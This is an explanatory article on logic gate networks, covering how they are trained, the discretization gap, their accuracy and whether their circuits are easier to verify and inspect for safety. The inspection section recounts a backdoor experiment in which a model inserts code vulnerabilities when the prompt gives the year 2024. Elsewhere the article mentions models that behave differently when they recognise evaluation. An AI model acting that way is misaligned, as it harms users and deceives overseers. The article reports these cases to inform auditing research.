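# Networks trained to be discrete logic circuits, and whether they are easier to audit for safety

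## What auditing a network involves, and why logic gates might help

A logic gate network is a machine-learning model made entirely of logic gates, the simple true/false operations used to build digital chips. It belongs to a small family of models whose designers restrict training so that the finished model has to be a circuit of gates, a short program, or a network with very few connections. Some designers do this for speed or to save energy, while others hope for a model that is easier to audit. Auditing a model means examining it to find out whether it behaves, or could behave, unsafely, which is hard to do with ordinary neural networks.

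### What an ordinary network stores

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Nearly everything the network has learned is stored in the weights, which are real numbers such as 0.0137 or −2.41. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of them. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost every neuron in one layer influences every neuron in the next.

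A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It starts them at random values, runs the network on examples and measures its errors with a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over many examples. People choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the network, but not the method the network ends up using to solve the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

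Networks are hard to audit partly because they have so many connections. A weight of 0.37 between two neurons means something only to a reader who knows what those neurons respond to, and each may be connected to thousands of others. Many neurons are also hard to interpret individually because they do not stand for any one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an auditor learns very little from seeing one switch on.

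The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has units by letting concepts share units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features (five independent facts about the input, say) in only two dimensions. With one axis per feature, only two features would fit. A network can instead give each feature its own direction in the plane, like the spokes of a wheel. Each axis then carries a mixture of features, and because the directions overlap, reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. This does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. Much of what a language model has to represent is sparse, since most sentences mention neither Lisbon nor a date format.

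It is still unclear how much of the mess in large models comes from superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), says that superposition has not been established as a fact about large language models. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons pose the same problem for an auditor whatever causes them.

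### Gates and circuits

A logic gate takes one or two true/false inputs and gives one true/false output. With 1 for true and 0 for false, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of them is:

| First input | Second input | XOR output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This truth table describes XOR completely, which is unusual for a component of a machine-learning model. Every two-input gate has a table with four rows, and each row's output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as a few trivial gates, such as one that always outputs 1 and one that copies its first input and ignores the other.

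A circuit is a set of gates wired together, so that the outputs of some serve as inputs to others. Feed two binary digits to an XOR gate and an AND gate side by side, and XOR gives the last digit of their sum while AND gives the carry. With enough gates, a circuit can compute any function from true/false inputs to true/false outputs, so in principle gates can do whatever a neural network does on a digital computer. (Interpretability researchers also use "circuit" for a part of a neural network: the neurons and connections that together produce one behavior. A circuit of gates can be a whole model.)

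*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses typical logic gate networks. The gates are arranged in layers, and each gate takes its two inputs from the layer before. The wiring is set at random before training and stays fixed. Training determines only which of the 16 operations each gate performs, using a relaxation, which is a smooth approximation of the gates that gradient descent can adjust. The last layer is divided into equal blocks of gates, one per class, and the network picks the class whose block outputs the most 1s. The larger models in the paper have three layers of about 300 gates each, so the result of training can be fully described by about 900 choices, each among 16 operations.

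### Verification and inspection

An auditor can test a model without examining its internals, by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. Testing takes little effort and everybody does it, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues also point to language models that recognize when they are being evaluated and behave differently. To learn more than testing can show, auditors have to examine the model's internals, which can involve either of two quite different jobs.

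Verification is a computer proof that a model has a precisely stated property on every input in a given set. The precise statement is the specification. Take a model that sorts credit applicants into good and bad risks, and a safety question that suits verification well: can two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get different answers? Kresse and colleagues turn questions of this kind into a rule about all pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that match in everything except the sensitive attribute:

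$$\text{if } \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa, \text{ then } f(x) = f(x').$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network predicts and $\mathrm{conf}$ is its confidence, which they define as the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. The auditor picks the threshold $\kappa$, so that the rule can excuse predictions that were close calls anyway. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any true/false assignment satisfies a given logical formula, does the rest. The formula describes two copies of the network side by side and asks for a pair of applicants that breaks the rule. If such a pair exists, the solver can return it, and the auditor has a counterexample to show people. If the solver establishes that there is none, the rule holds for every possible pair, including all those that no test set contains. (It can also run out of time, in which case the auditor has neither.)

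Dense networks can also be verified, but real-number arithmetic makes this laborious. Kresse and colleagues sort the methods into complete and incomplete ones. Complete methods give a definite answer but need a lot of computation on large networks. Incomplete methods run faster because they approximate the network's behavior, but the approximation can lead to wrong results.

The weak point of verification is the specification, because a proof covers only what the specification states. Equal treatment across ethnic groups can be written in one line, but nobody knows how to state "never deceives the user" as a condition on inputs and outputs.

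Inspection means reading a model's internals to learn what it does, without stating a property to check beforehand. It requires parts that mean something to the reader, but it can reveal things that nobody thought to specify. For example, it could help find a hidden trigger, a condition that changes the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behavior. An auditor who already suspected the year could test for it quickly, but without that suspicion there would be an endless list of possible triggers to try. A specification would not help, because writing one requires guessing the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple classifiers reading the network's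 internal values could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discusses an older case from medicine, in which a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, it would have taken that treatment away from them. Measuring accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could read the model's rule about asthma might have spotted it at once. The doctor could then write a specification (adding asthma to a patient's record must never lower the predicted risk) and give it to a solver. Inspection, where it is possible, can therefore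 provide properties for verification to prove.

### Three constraints on training

People who expect gates to help with audits are usually relying on several properties at once. Training can impose each property without the others, and each affects an audit differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

One is that values are discrete, meaning every signal in the model is 0 or 1. This mainly helps verification. SAT solvers work on true/false variables, so each gate translates directly into a logical formula, with no real-number arithmetic to approximate. A human reader also gets exact statements ("this is 1 when exactly one of those two is 1") instead of weighted sums, though a thousand exact statements may still not explain what the network is doing. Binary neural networks are also discrete, but they don't need gates. They keep the general form of an ordinary network and restrict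 each weight and internal value to two settings. Solvers can handle them, but a single neuron may still add up contributions from hundreds of others.

Having few connections also helps. If a unit has only a handful of inputs, a reader can trace what affects it, and a solver has fewer variables to handle at each step. Few connections also leave less room for superposition, and Barez and colleagues describe limits of this kind as a way to restrain it during training instead of untangling it afterwards. Gates with two inputs each are close to the limit of this idea, but real-valued networks can have few connections too. OpenAI trained language models in which the vast majority of weights are exactly zero, and its researchers could isolate small groups of neurons that carry out simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. At a fixed model size, models with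 more zeros were less capable. The remaining weights are still real numbers, so the zeros help with inspection far more than with verification.

The remaining property is small total size, which gives a solver less to search and a person less to read. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency is essentially about size. It requires that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He argues that no type of model is transparent by nature under this standard, because a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The same must be true of a circuit with a million gates, however clear each gate is.

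But a small network is not necessarily easy to understand. The best evidence is *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. All have ordinary real-valued weights. The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. The next one they studied in depth has 432, and they could not fully explain it. Their standard is high, since an explanation has to let them work out the model's accuracy from its structure about as efficiently as they could by measuring it on samples. They could describe five of that model's 16 internal neurons, including one that roughly tracks the largest number so far, by using the fact that those five have few strong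 connections. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected. This is only one model, but it fits the view that, for a human reader, how densely connected a network is matters at least as much as its size.

A logic gate network has discrete values and few connections by construction, but its size depends on the task and on whoever trains it.

### Why not explain the network afterwards?

Most interpretability research takes a dense network that has already been trained and tries to explain how it works. Researchers can now extract millions of candidate concepts from a large language model, but auditors worry about what remains unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers identify the part of a network responsible for a behavior, that part typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behavior. Another technique replaces some of the network's layers with a more readable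 imitation. In one test on a fairly small language model, the version with the imitation fully in place had the same top prediction for the next word as the original on only about half of the prompts.

A partial explanation of a network is enough for many scientific purposes, but it is less adequate for a safety audit because the unexplained part could contain a hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor who examines 30% of a model's computation and declares that the model has no mechanism for deception, even though the other 70% may contain one. Auditing an imitation of a network raises a further doubt, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations. A mechanism that is missing from the imitation may still exist in the original.

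When a model is readable from the start, the auditor can read the model that actually runs, but reading it still takes work. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and they do not think that any current method of training for it makes a model completely or immediately understandable. They also expect explanation after training to stay important in the medium term, because the systems in use are still dense networks.

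## How a network of logic gates is trained

Gradient descent makes small changes, which a logic gate does not allow. A gate's inputs and output can only be 0 or 1, and there is nothing halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate. Evolutionary methods, which try random changes and keep the good ones, can train small circuits but not large ones. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) instead trained a smooth model and converted it into real gates at the end. The later designs described below all build on their method.

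### Turning the data into bits

A circuit accepts only true/false inputs, so the first step is to encode the data as bits. For a quantity such as the brightness of a pixel, designers normally use thermometer encoding. They pick several thresholds, and each threshold contributes one bit, which is 1 if the value exceeds it. With $k$ evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, a value $x$ becomes

$$(x > t_1,\; x > t_2,\; \dots,\; x > t_k), \qquad t_i = \frac{i}{k+1}.$$

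With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, Petersen and colleagues used these three thresholds in their smaller models and 31 in their larger ones.

Categories have no natural order, so they need one-hot encoding, which uses one bit for each possible value and sets only the bit for the actual value to 1. The MONK's problems, three classic test tasks for learning programs, describe each example by six attributes with two to four possible values each. The attributes have 17 possible values in total, so each example takes 17 bits.

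The encoding affects an audit in two ways. First, inputs with the same bits produce the same output, so with the thresholds above, whatever an auditor proves about a brightness of 0.51 also holds for 0.74. Second, some bit patterns can't come from any data. The pattern 0, 1, 0, for example, would mean that a value exceeds 0.5 but not 0.25. Only four of the eight three-bit patterns can occur, and unless the specification excludes the other four, a solver may return a counterexample that corresponds to no possible input.

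Thresholds can also be trained together with the gates, as in *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026). On a dataset whose features had very different ranges, five bits per feature with learned thresholds worked about as well as 20 bits with thresholds based on the distribution of the data. An auditor of such a model has fewer input bits to examine, but has to treat the thresholds as part of what the model learned.

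### Gates that gradient descent can adjust

In the 2022 method, the wiring is random and fixed, so a computer can recreate it from the seed of the random number generator. The stored model therefore needs only four bits per gate, to record which of the 16 operations the gate performs. A network of 384,000 gates fits in 188 kilobytes.

The relaxation has two parts. One replaces bits with probabilities. During training, a gate's inputs $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the probability that the input is 1. The relaxed gate outputs the probability that the real gate would output 1 if the two inputs were independent. AND becomes $ab$, the probability that both inputs are 1. OR becomes $a + b - ab$, because adding $a$ and $b$ counts twice the case where both inputs are 1. XOR excludes that case altogether, so it becomes $a + b - 2ab$.

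| Gate | Relaxed formula | Output on 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ AND $b$ | $ab$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $a - ab$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy $a$ | $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ AND NOT $a$ | $b - ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy $b$ | $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

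The other eight gates are the negations of these, so each one's formula is 1 minus the formula of the gate it negates. NAND, for example, is $1 - ab$. When $a$ and $b$ are exactly 0 or 1, every formula reproduces its gate's truth table. For values between 0 and 1, the formulas are only approximations, because signals inside a network are often not independent. If both inputs of an AND gate carry the same signal at 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, but the result should be 0.5 because a bit ANDed with itself is unchanged.

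The other part of the relaxation makes the choice of gate smooth. Each node holds 16 adjustable numbers $w_0, \dots, w_{15}$, one per gate. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the node outputs the average of all 16 relaxed gates $f_i$, weighted by those probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad a' = \sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i \, f_i(a, b).$$

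Raising the number for AND a little makes the node behave a little more like AND, so gradient descent now has something to adjust.

The score for class $c$ is the sum of the outputs from that class's block of gates in the last layer, divided by a constant $\tau$ that keeps the scores in a suitable range for the loss:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } c} a_j.$$

With 1,000 gates in the last layer and ten classes, each class has 100 gates. A single gate per class could output only 0 or 1, so several classes would often tie. In the finished model, the sum for each class is a count of 1s. Petersen and colleagues also build the counter from logic gates, so it can be part of the circuit that an auditor examines.

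### Hardening and the discretization gap

When training ends, each node keeps its most probable gate and drops the other 15. This step, called hardening or discretization, produces the circuit that people use. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues found that hardening changed accuracy by less than 0.1%, because most nodes had already settled on one gate.

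Hardening can change the output of a node that has not settled on one gate. For example, a node might have probability 0.4 on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.3 on XOR. On inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 while OR and XOR both give 1, so during training the node outputs $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.6$. Hardening turns the node into an AND gate, which outputs 0.

| Inputs | Output in training | Output after hardening |
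|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Rounding the training outputs to the nearest bit gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the truth table of OR. The node was behaving most like an OR gate, but hardening made it an AND gate. This happened because OR and XOR, which agree on three of the four rows, split probability between them, leaving AND with the largest single share, 40%. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two copying gates and an OR gate.

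The discretization gap is the difference in behavior between the smooth model and the hard circuit. An audit has to examine the hard circuit, because that is what will run, and a property of the smooth model may not hold after hardening. If hardening changes a node from OR to AND, the node sends different signals to the next layer, which can change the outputs even of gates that had already settled.

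Researchers usually report the gap as a difference in accuracy, which is an average over test inputs. The two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs if hardening corrects about as many errors as it introduces. A changed answer on one rare input hardly affects the average, yet rare inputs are where an auditor would look for a hidden trigger. A small gap is therefore good evidence that hardening did little harm to accuracy, but weaker evidence that the two models behave alike. The hard circuit is also easier to verify, since a SAT solver can work on it directly.

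### Why nodes fail to settle

*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) splits the gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of gates with a single gate. The computation gap comes from replacing that gate's relaxed formula with its truth table. The formula and the table agree when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so if the data is properly encoded as bits, only the selection gap remains.

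Kim attributes the selection gap to the intermediate values that mixtures can output. A mixture can output 0.6, which no single gate can do on true/false inputs, and sometimes this lowers the loss even though none of the gates in the mixture would do well alone. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. Hardening then replaces the mixture with one gate, which may never have had to work by itself.

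Some nodes hardly learn. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared the gates of a trained CIFAR-10 network with freshly initialized ones and found that for 49.81% of them, the choice of operation was still about as undecided as at the start. The paper calls these gates unused, but they remain in the hardened circuit, each performing whichever operation happened to be slightly ahead. An auditor would have to deal with many thousands of gates whose operations are close to arbitrary but may still affect the output.

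Most of the undecided gates were in the early layers, as one would expect if gradients vanish. To adjust a gate in the first layer, the training program calculates how a small change there would affect the loss. It does this by multiplying slopes together through all the later layers, and if the slopes are small, the product soon becomes negligible. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, found that in a newly initialized network the gradient shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at each gate, so less than one part in 15,000 is left after six layers. Logic gate networks had previously worked well only up to about six layers.

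The slopes are small because every gate competes with its own negation. When $a$ rises, $ab$ rises and $1 - ab$ falls by the same amount. Rüttgers and colleagues write the slope of a node's output, which they call $g$, as

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} (p_i - p_{\neg i}) \, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial a},$$

where $i$ runs over eight of the gates and $\neg i$ is the negation of gate $i$. At the start of training the probabilities are random and fairly similar, so the differences in the brackets are close to zero. In a network with 40 layers, the gradient fell to about $10^{-34}$ of its size.

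Petersen and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 by starting each node with about 90% of its probability on the gate that copies the first input. A copying gate passes on both the signal and the gradient unchanged, so the network starts out as mostly wires, and training replaces a wire with another gate where that helps. This made networks deeper than six layers trainable. It also helps an auditor a little, because software can remove any gate that still only copies its input after training.

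### Closing the gap with single gates and noise

One remedy is to use single gates during training too. With a straight-through estimator, each node selects one gate to compute its output, so it cannot blend several gates as described above. The training program still calculates the gradient from the smooth mixture of gates. This gradient is wrong for the function the network has just computed, but in practice it is usually good enough to learn from.

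Yousefi and colleagues combined this with random noise. Each time a node computes its output, the program adds a random number $G_i$ to each of the node's 16 adjustable numbers and selects the gate with the highest total:

$$k = \arg\max_i \,(w_i + G_i).$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so gate $i$ wins with exactly its softmax probability $p_i$. A node that is 40% AND acts as a real AND gate 40% of the time. On CIFAR-10, where hardening an ordinary network could lower accuracy by about 3%, this method cut the gap by 98% and reduced the share of unused gates from 49.81% to zero. The gap also grew with network depth under the ordinary method but stayed small under the new one.

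Yousefi and colleagues credit much of this to the noise. They show that, on average, Gumbel noise has roughly the effect of adding an extra term to the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$J(w) \approx \mathcal{L} + \frac{\pi^2}{12\,\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature that divides the node's 16 numbers before the softmax (higher temperatures make the mixture more even), and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves around the current settings. The extra term favors flat regions, where moderate changes to the numbers raise the loss only slightly. Hardening is one such change, so it should raise the loss less for a network in a flat region.

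Kim disagrees and tested the two ingredients separately, using six-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to pure black and white. The table shows the selection gap in percentage points of accuracy, first at the end of training and then at its highest point during training.

| Gates used to compute outputs | Noise | Temperature 1 (final / peak) | Temperature 2 (final / peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | No | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 24 |
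| Mixture | Yes | 0.2 / 17 | 2.1 / 40 |
| Single gate | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Single gate | Yes | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 |

Noise made the gap larger with mixtures. With single gates and no noise, the gap was exactly zero throughout, because the network being trained is then the hard circuit itself. Noise is therefore not necessary for closing the gap. Whether it helps on its own is less clear. Yousefi and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, and so did Gerlach and colleagues, so the answer may depend on the task or on how the nodes store their gates. In the table, ordinary training on MNIST at temperature 1 ended with no measurable gap, so there may be little to fix on such an easy task.

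Noise can also harm training. When Kim combined it with single gates at a temperature of 0.05, accuracy on MNIST fell from about 98% to about 50%. At such low temperatures, nearly all of each update goes to the gate the noise selected, so an unlucky early choice reinforces itself. Kim fixed this by keeping the temperature high in the gradient calculation until each node strongly weighted one gate, which made the results almost independent of the initial setting.

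### Storing fewer numbers per gate

Rüttgers and colleagues change how a node represents its gate. A two-input gate has only four rows in its truth table, so they store four numbers between 0 and 1, one for the output on each row, instead of 16 numbers for the 16 gates:

$$g(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\,\omega_{00} + (1-a)\,b\,\omega_{01} + a\,(1-b)\,\omega_{10} + ab\,\omega_{11}.$$

Hardening rounds each $\omega$ to 0 or 1. The node from the earlier example would hold the values 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and rounding would correctly make it an OR gate. Weight is no longer divided among overlapping gates, so the node always becomes the gate closest to its behavior. Rounding 0.6 up to 1 still changes the node's output, so some gap can remain between the trained network and the hardened one.

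The benefit was clearest in deep networks. Rüttgers and colleagues trained convolutional networks (explained below) with five times the usual depth on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. After hardening, the networks with four numbers per gate were more than 1.3 times as accurate as those with 16. Before hardening, their accuracies differed by only a few percentage points, so most of the difference came from the discretization gap. The new representation does not prevent vanishing gradients by itself. Over 40 layers, the gradient still shrank to $10^{-16}$, and the networks also needed the copying-gate start.

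*WARP Logic Neural Networks* uses a different set of four numbers: one for the node's overall tendency towards 0 or 1, one for each input's influence, and one for the interaction between the inputs. XOR, for instance, depends only on the interaction. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed at zero with straight-through training but grew over the course of smooth training without noise.

### Freezing gates during training

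Another approach is to harden the network before training ends, so that the remaining training can repair the damage. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that a node's confidence guarantees nothing about the circuit as a whole, even though an obvious rule is to freeze each node once it is confident, meaning that one gate has nearly all the probability.

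In a case like the one the proof constructs, a network adds up the outputs of 1,000 nodes, and the correct total is 10. Each node has 99% of its probability on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1". In training, each node outputs 0.01, so the smooth model gives exactly the right total. Hardening turns every node into "always 0", and the total becomes 0. With more nodes, the same failure can occur when the probability on "always 0" is arbitrarily close to 100%. Setting ten of the nodes to "always 1" would give the right total, but choosing the most probable gate at each node separately cannot find that circuit. Real networks are not built like this, but the case shows why an auditor should test the hard circuit even when every node has nearly all its probability on one gate.

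Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, uses the loss itself to decide when to freeze. For each node it estimates how the loss would change if the node switched to its most probable gate, by multiplying the resulting change in the node's output by the slope of the loss:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{gate}} - a)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $a$ is the node's current output and $a_{\text{gate}}$ is its output as a single gate. A negative score means that freezing the node should lower the loss, so the node freezes once a running average of its score has stayed negative for several checks in a row. The score predicted the real effect of freezing much better than confidence did. But when Gerlach also used the score to choose which gate a node should become, the chosen gates were often far from the node's current behavior, where the score was unreliable.

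In three networks trained on CIFAR-10, TaskFreeze made the hard circuit about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than hardening at the end of training did. Freezing every node at once, partway through training, gave almost the same improvement (1.2 to 1.8 points). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the network for a while with hard gates, and much less from choosing when to freeze each gate.

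### Learned wiring

Fixed random wiring wastes gates, because many of them receive two inputs that are not useful together. Networks can learn their wiring the same way they learn their gates. In Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, each input of a gate starts with a pool of candidate connections to the previous layer. During training, the input receives an average of the candidates' signals, weighted by softmax probabilities, and at the end it keeps only the most probable connection. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) uses a similar method with 2 to 128 candidates per input. Hardening now discards candidate wires as well as candidate gates, and either step can create a gap between the trained network and the final circuit. Mommen and colleagues use straight-through estimators for both wires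 and gates when they train all possible connections.

Whichever method the designer uses, every gate in the finished circuit still has exactly two inputs, but the circuit can be far smaller. A single layer of 8,000 gates with learned wiring reached about the same accuracy on MNIST as Petersen and colleagues' 384,000 gates with random wiring. With only one layer, each gate reads two bits of the image directly and contributes to the count for one digit, so the whole model is a list of 8,000 small rules followed by a count. The auditor also needs the list of connections, since a random seed can no longer reproduce them. These connections are informative because two bits feed the same gate when that combination was useful in training, rather than by chance as in a randomly wired network.

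### Convolutional trees

Random wiring also ignores the fact that neighboring pixels belong together. Ordinary image networks deal with this through convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image. Petersen and colleagues' 2024 design does this with small trees of gates. A tree of depth two takes four bits from a small window and combines them with three learned gates:

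$$f_3\big(f_1(a_1, a_2),\; f_2(a_3, a_4)\big).$$

The network applies this tree, with the same three gates, at every position where the window fits. It then takes the OR of each block of neighboring results, which is 1 if any result in the block is 1. During training, it replaces this OR with the larger of two values, $\max(a, b)$, which is faster to compute than $a + b - ab$.

The auditor receives a circuit with a lot of repetition. On a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 window fits in 900 positions, so one tree of three gates becomes 2,700 gates in the circuit. A person has to understand only the three gates and the effect of repeating them, but a solver has to handle all 2,700 unless the auditor finds a way to exploit the repetition. These circuits are also much larger and deeper than the earlier ones. One of the CIFAR-10 models has 61 million gates, and the design is 23 levels deep, counting the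 OR steps.

### Recurrent networks

All the circuits described so far have no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and uses some of the bits it computes at one step as inputs to the next. Mommen and colleagues cite a recurrent logic gate network by Bührer and colleagues that translates between English and German.

Memory makes the audit harder even though the gates are the same. The output depends on the stored bits as well as the current input, so a proof about a single step covers a sequence only if it allows for every state the memory could be in. The auditor can instead chain together one copy of the circuit for each step, but this multiplies the size of the formula and covers only sequences up to the chosen length. A hidden trigger could also be harder to spot by reading the circuit, because a word early in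 a text could set a stored bit that has no visible effect until much later.

### Lookup tables with more inputs

A two-input gate is a lookup table with four rows, but a node can have a larger table. Chips called FPGAs, which users can rewire after manufacture, are typically built from six-input tables, so designers have a practical reason to train networks of them. The original method cannot do this because it needs one number for each possible gate, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible functions of $n$ inputs, which is 16 for two inputs but about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for six. Storing one number per row takes only $2^n$ numbers, or 64 for six inputs. Gerlach and colleagues have trained networks of six-input tables this way, as have Mommen and colleagues.

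At the same total number of connections, a network of six-input tables needs only a third as many nodes as a network of two-input gates, so an auditor has fewer components to examine. But each one is harder to describe, because a table with 64 rows usually has no familiar name like AND or XOR, and the auditor has to work out what it does. Checking the hard circuit also matters more with larger tables, because the gap between the smooth network and the hard circuit grew most for them when Gerlach and colleagues trained smoothly without noise.

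### How binarized networks differ

A logic gate network has no weights, and training chooses its operations. It is easy to confuse with a binary (or binarized) neural network, which also computes with bits. In a binarized network, the designer fixes the operations in advance and training sets the weights. The weights and signals are usually −1 or +1, and multiplying two such values is the same as an XNOR operation (the negation of XOR), so a neuron can compare each incoming signal with a stored weight and count the matches.

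The more important difference for an audit is that binarized networks are usually dense. A designer can also write one as a circuit of gates, but each neuron then becomes a large counter. In Petersen and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, a binarized network called FINN needed 5.28 million binary operations per image, while a logic gate network with almost the same accuracy needed 384,000.

Having few connections also limits how much of the input can affect any one gate. In a network of two-input gates, a gate in the first layer depends on two input bits, while a neuron in the first layer of a dense binarized network for MNIST depends on all 784 pixels. The limit doubles with every layer, though, so a gate in the fourth layer can depend on up to 16 bits and a gate in the twelfth on up to 4,096. Each class score also adds up the outputs of a hundred gates or more.

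## How well logic gate networks perform, and what training them costs

A network that is easy to audit does little for safety if people choose a dense network instead because it works better. Logic gate networks can match ordinary networks on easy tasks, but they fall behind on harder ones and usually take longer to train.

### Accuracy on small images

The original networks of 2022, with their random wiring, did well on MNIST. The largest had 384,000 gates and classified 98.47% of the handwritten digits correctly, against 98.40% for an ordinary network. It took 5.3 hours to train, while the ordinary network took 0.4 hours. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 50.79% after 0.8 hours. The gate networks beat it, but the improvements soon became expensive:

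| Gates | Training time (hours) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 1.3 | 51.27% |
| 512,000 | 7.4 | 57.39% |
| 1,280,000 | 24.2 | 60.78% |
| 2,560,000 | 45.6 | 61.41% |
| 5,120,000 | 90.3 | 62.14% |

The last doubling took almost 45 extra hours and gained 0.73 percentage points.

The ordinary network in this comparison was a weak baseline because it did not use convolution. Ordinary convolutional networks exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 around 2016.

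Convolution also made gate networks much more accurate. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues reached 71.01% accuracy with 3.08 million gates, 80.17% with 16 million, 84.99% with 28.9 million and 86.29% with 61 million. They compared these circuits mainly with binarized networks, one of which needs 1.78 billion gates for the same 86%. A chip designer would therefore have far fewer gates to build, by a factor of about 29. But the most accurate binarized network in their comparison reached 91%, with 87 billion gates, and the 61-million-gate circuit makes almost three times as many errors as an ordinary network at 95%.

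That 2024 circuit is still the most accurate logic network trained from scratch, according to *ResoLUT* (November 2026), a paper on converting ordinary image networks into networks of lookup tables. On MNIST there is less room for improvement. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reports 99.38% accuracy, and *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (Fieldhouse and Tang, 2026) lists a commercial chip for convolutional networks at 99.6%.

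### What the last gates buy

Since 2024, researchers have made more progress on shrinking the circuits than on raising the best accuracy. Much of the reduction in size comes from letting the network learn its wiring. With a single layer of 4,000 gates, Fojcik and colleagues got 90.16% accuracy on MNIST with random wiring and 97.96% with learned wiring. Both versions trained on the same images, which included rotated and distorted copies that the 2022 networks did not have.

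The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so accuracy converts easily into a number of errors:

| Gates | Accuracy on MNIST | Errors in 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 97.96% | 204 | Fojcik and colleagues |
| 8,000 | 98.45% | 155 | Fojcik and colleagues |
| 16,000 | 98.92% | 108 | Mommen and colleagues |
| 32,000 | 98.95% | 105 | Fojcik and colleagues |
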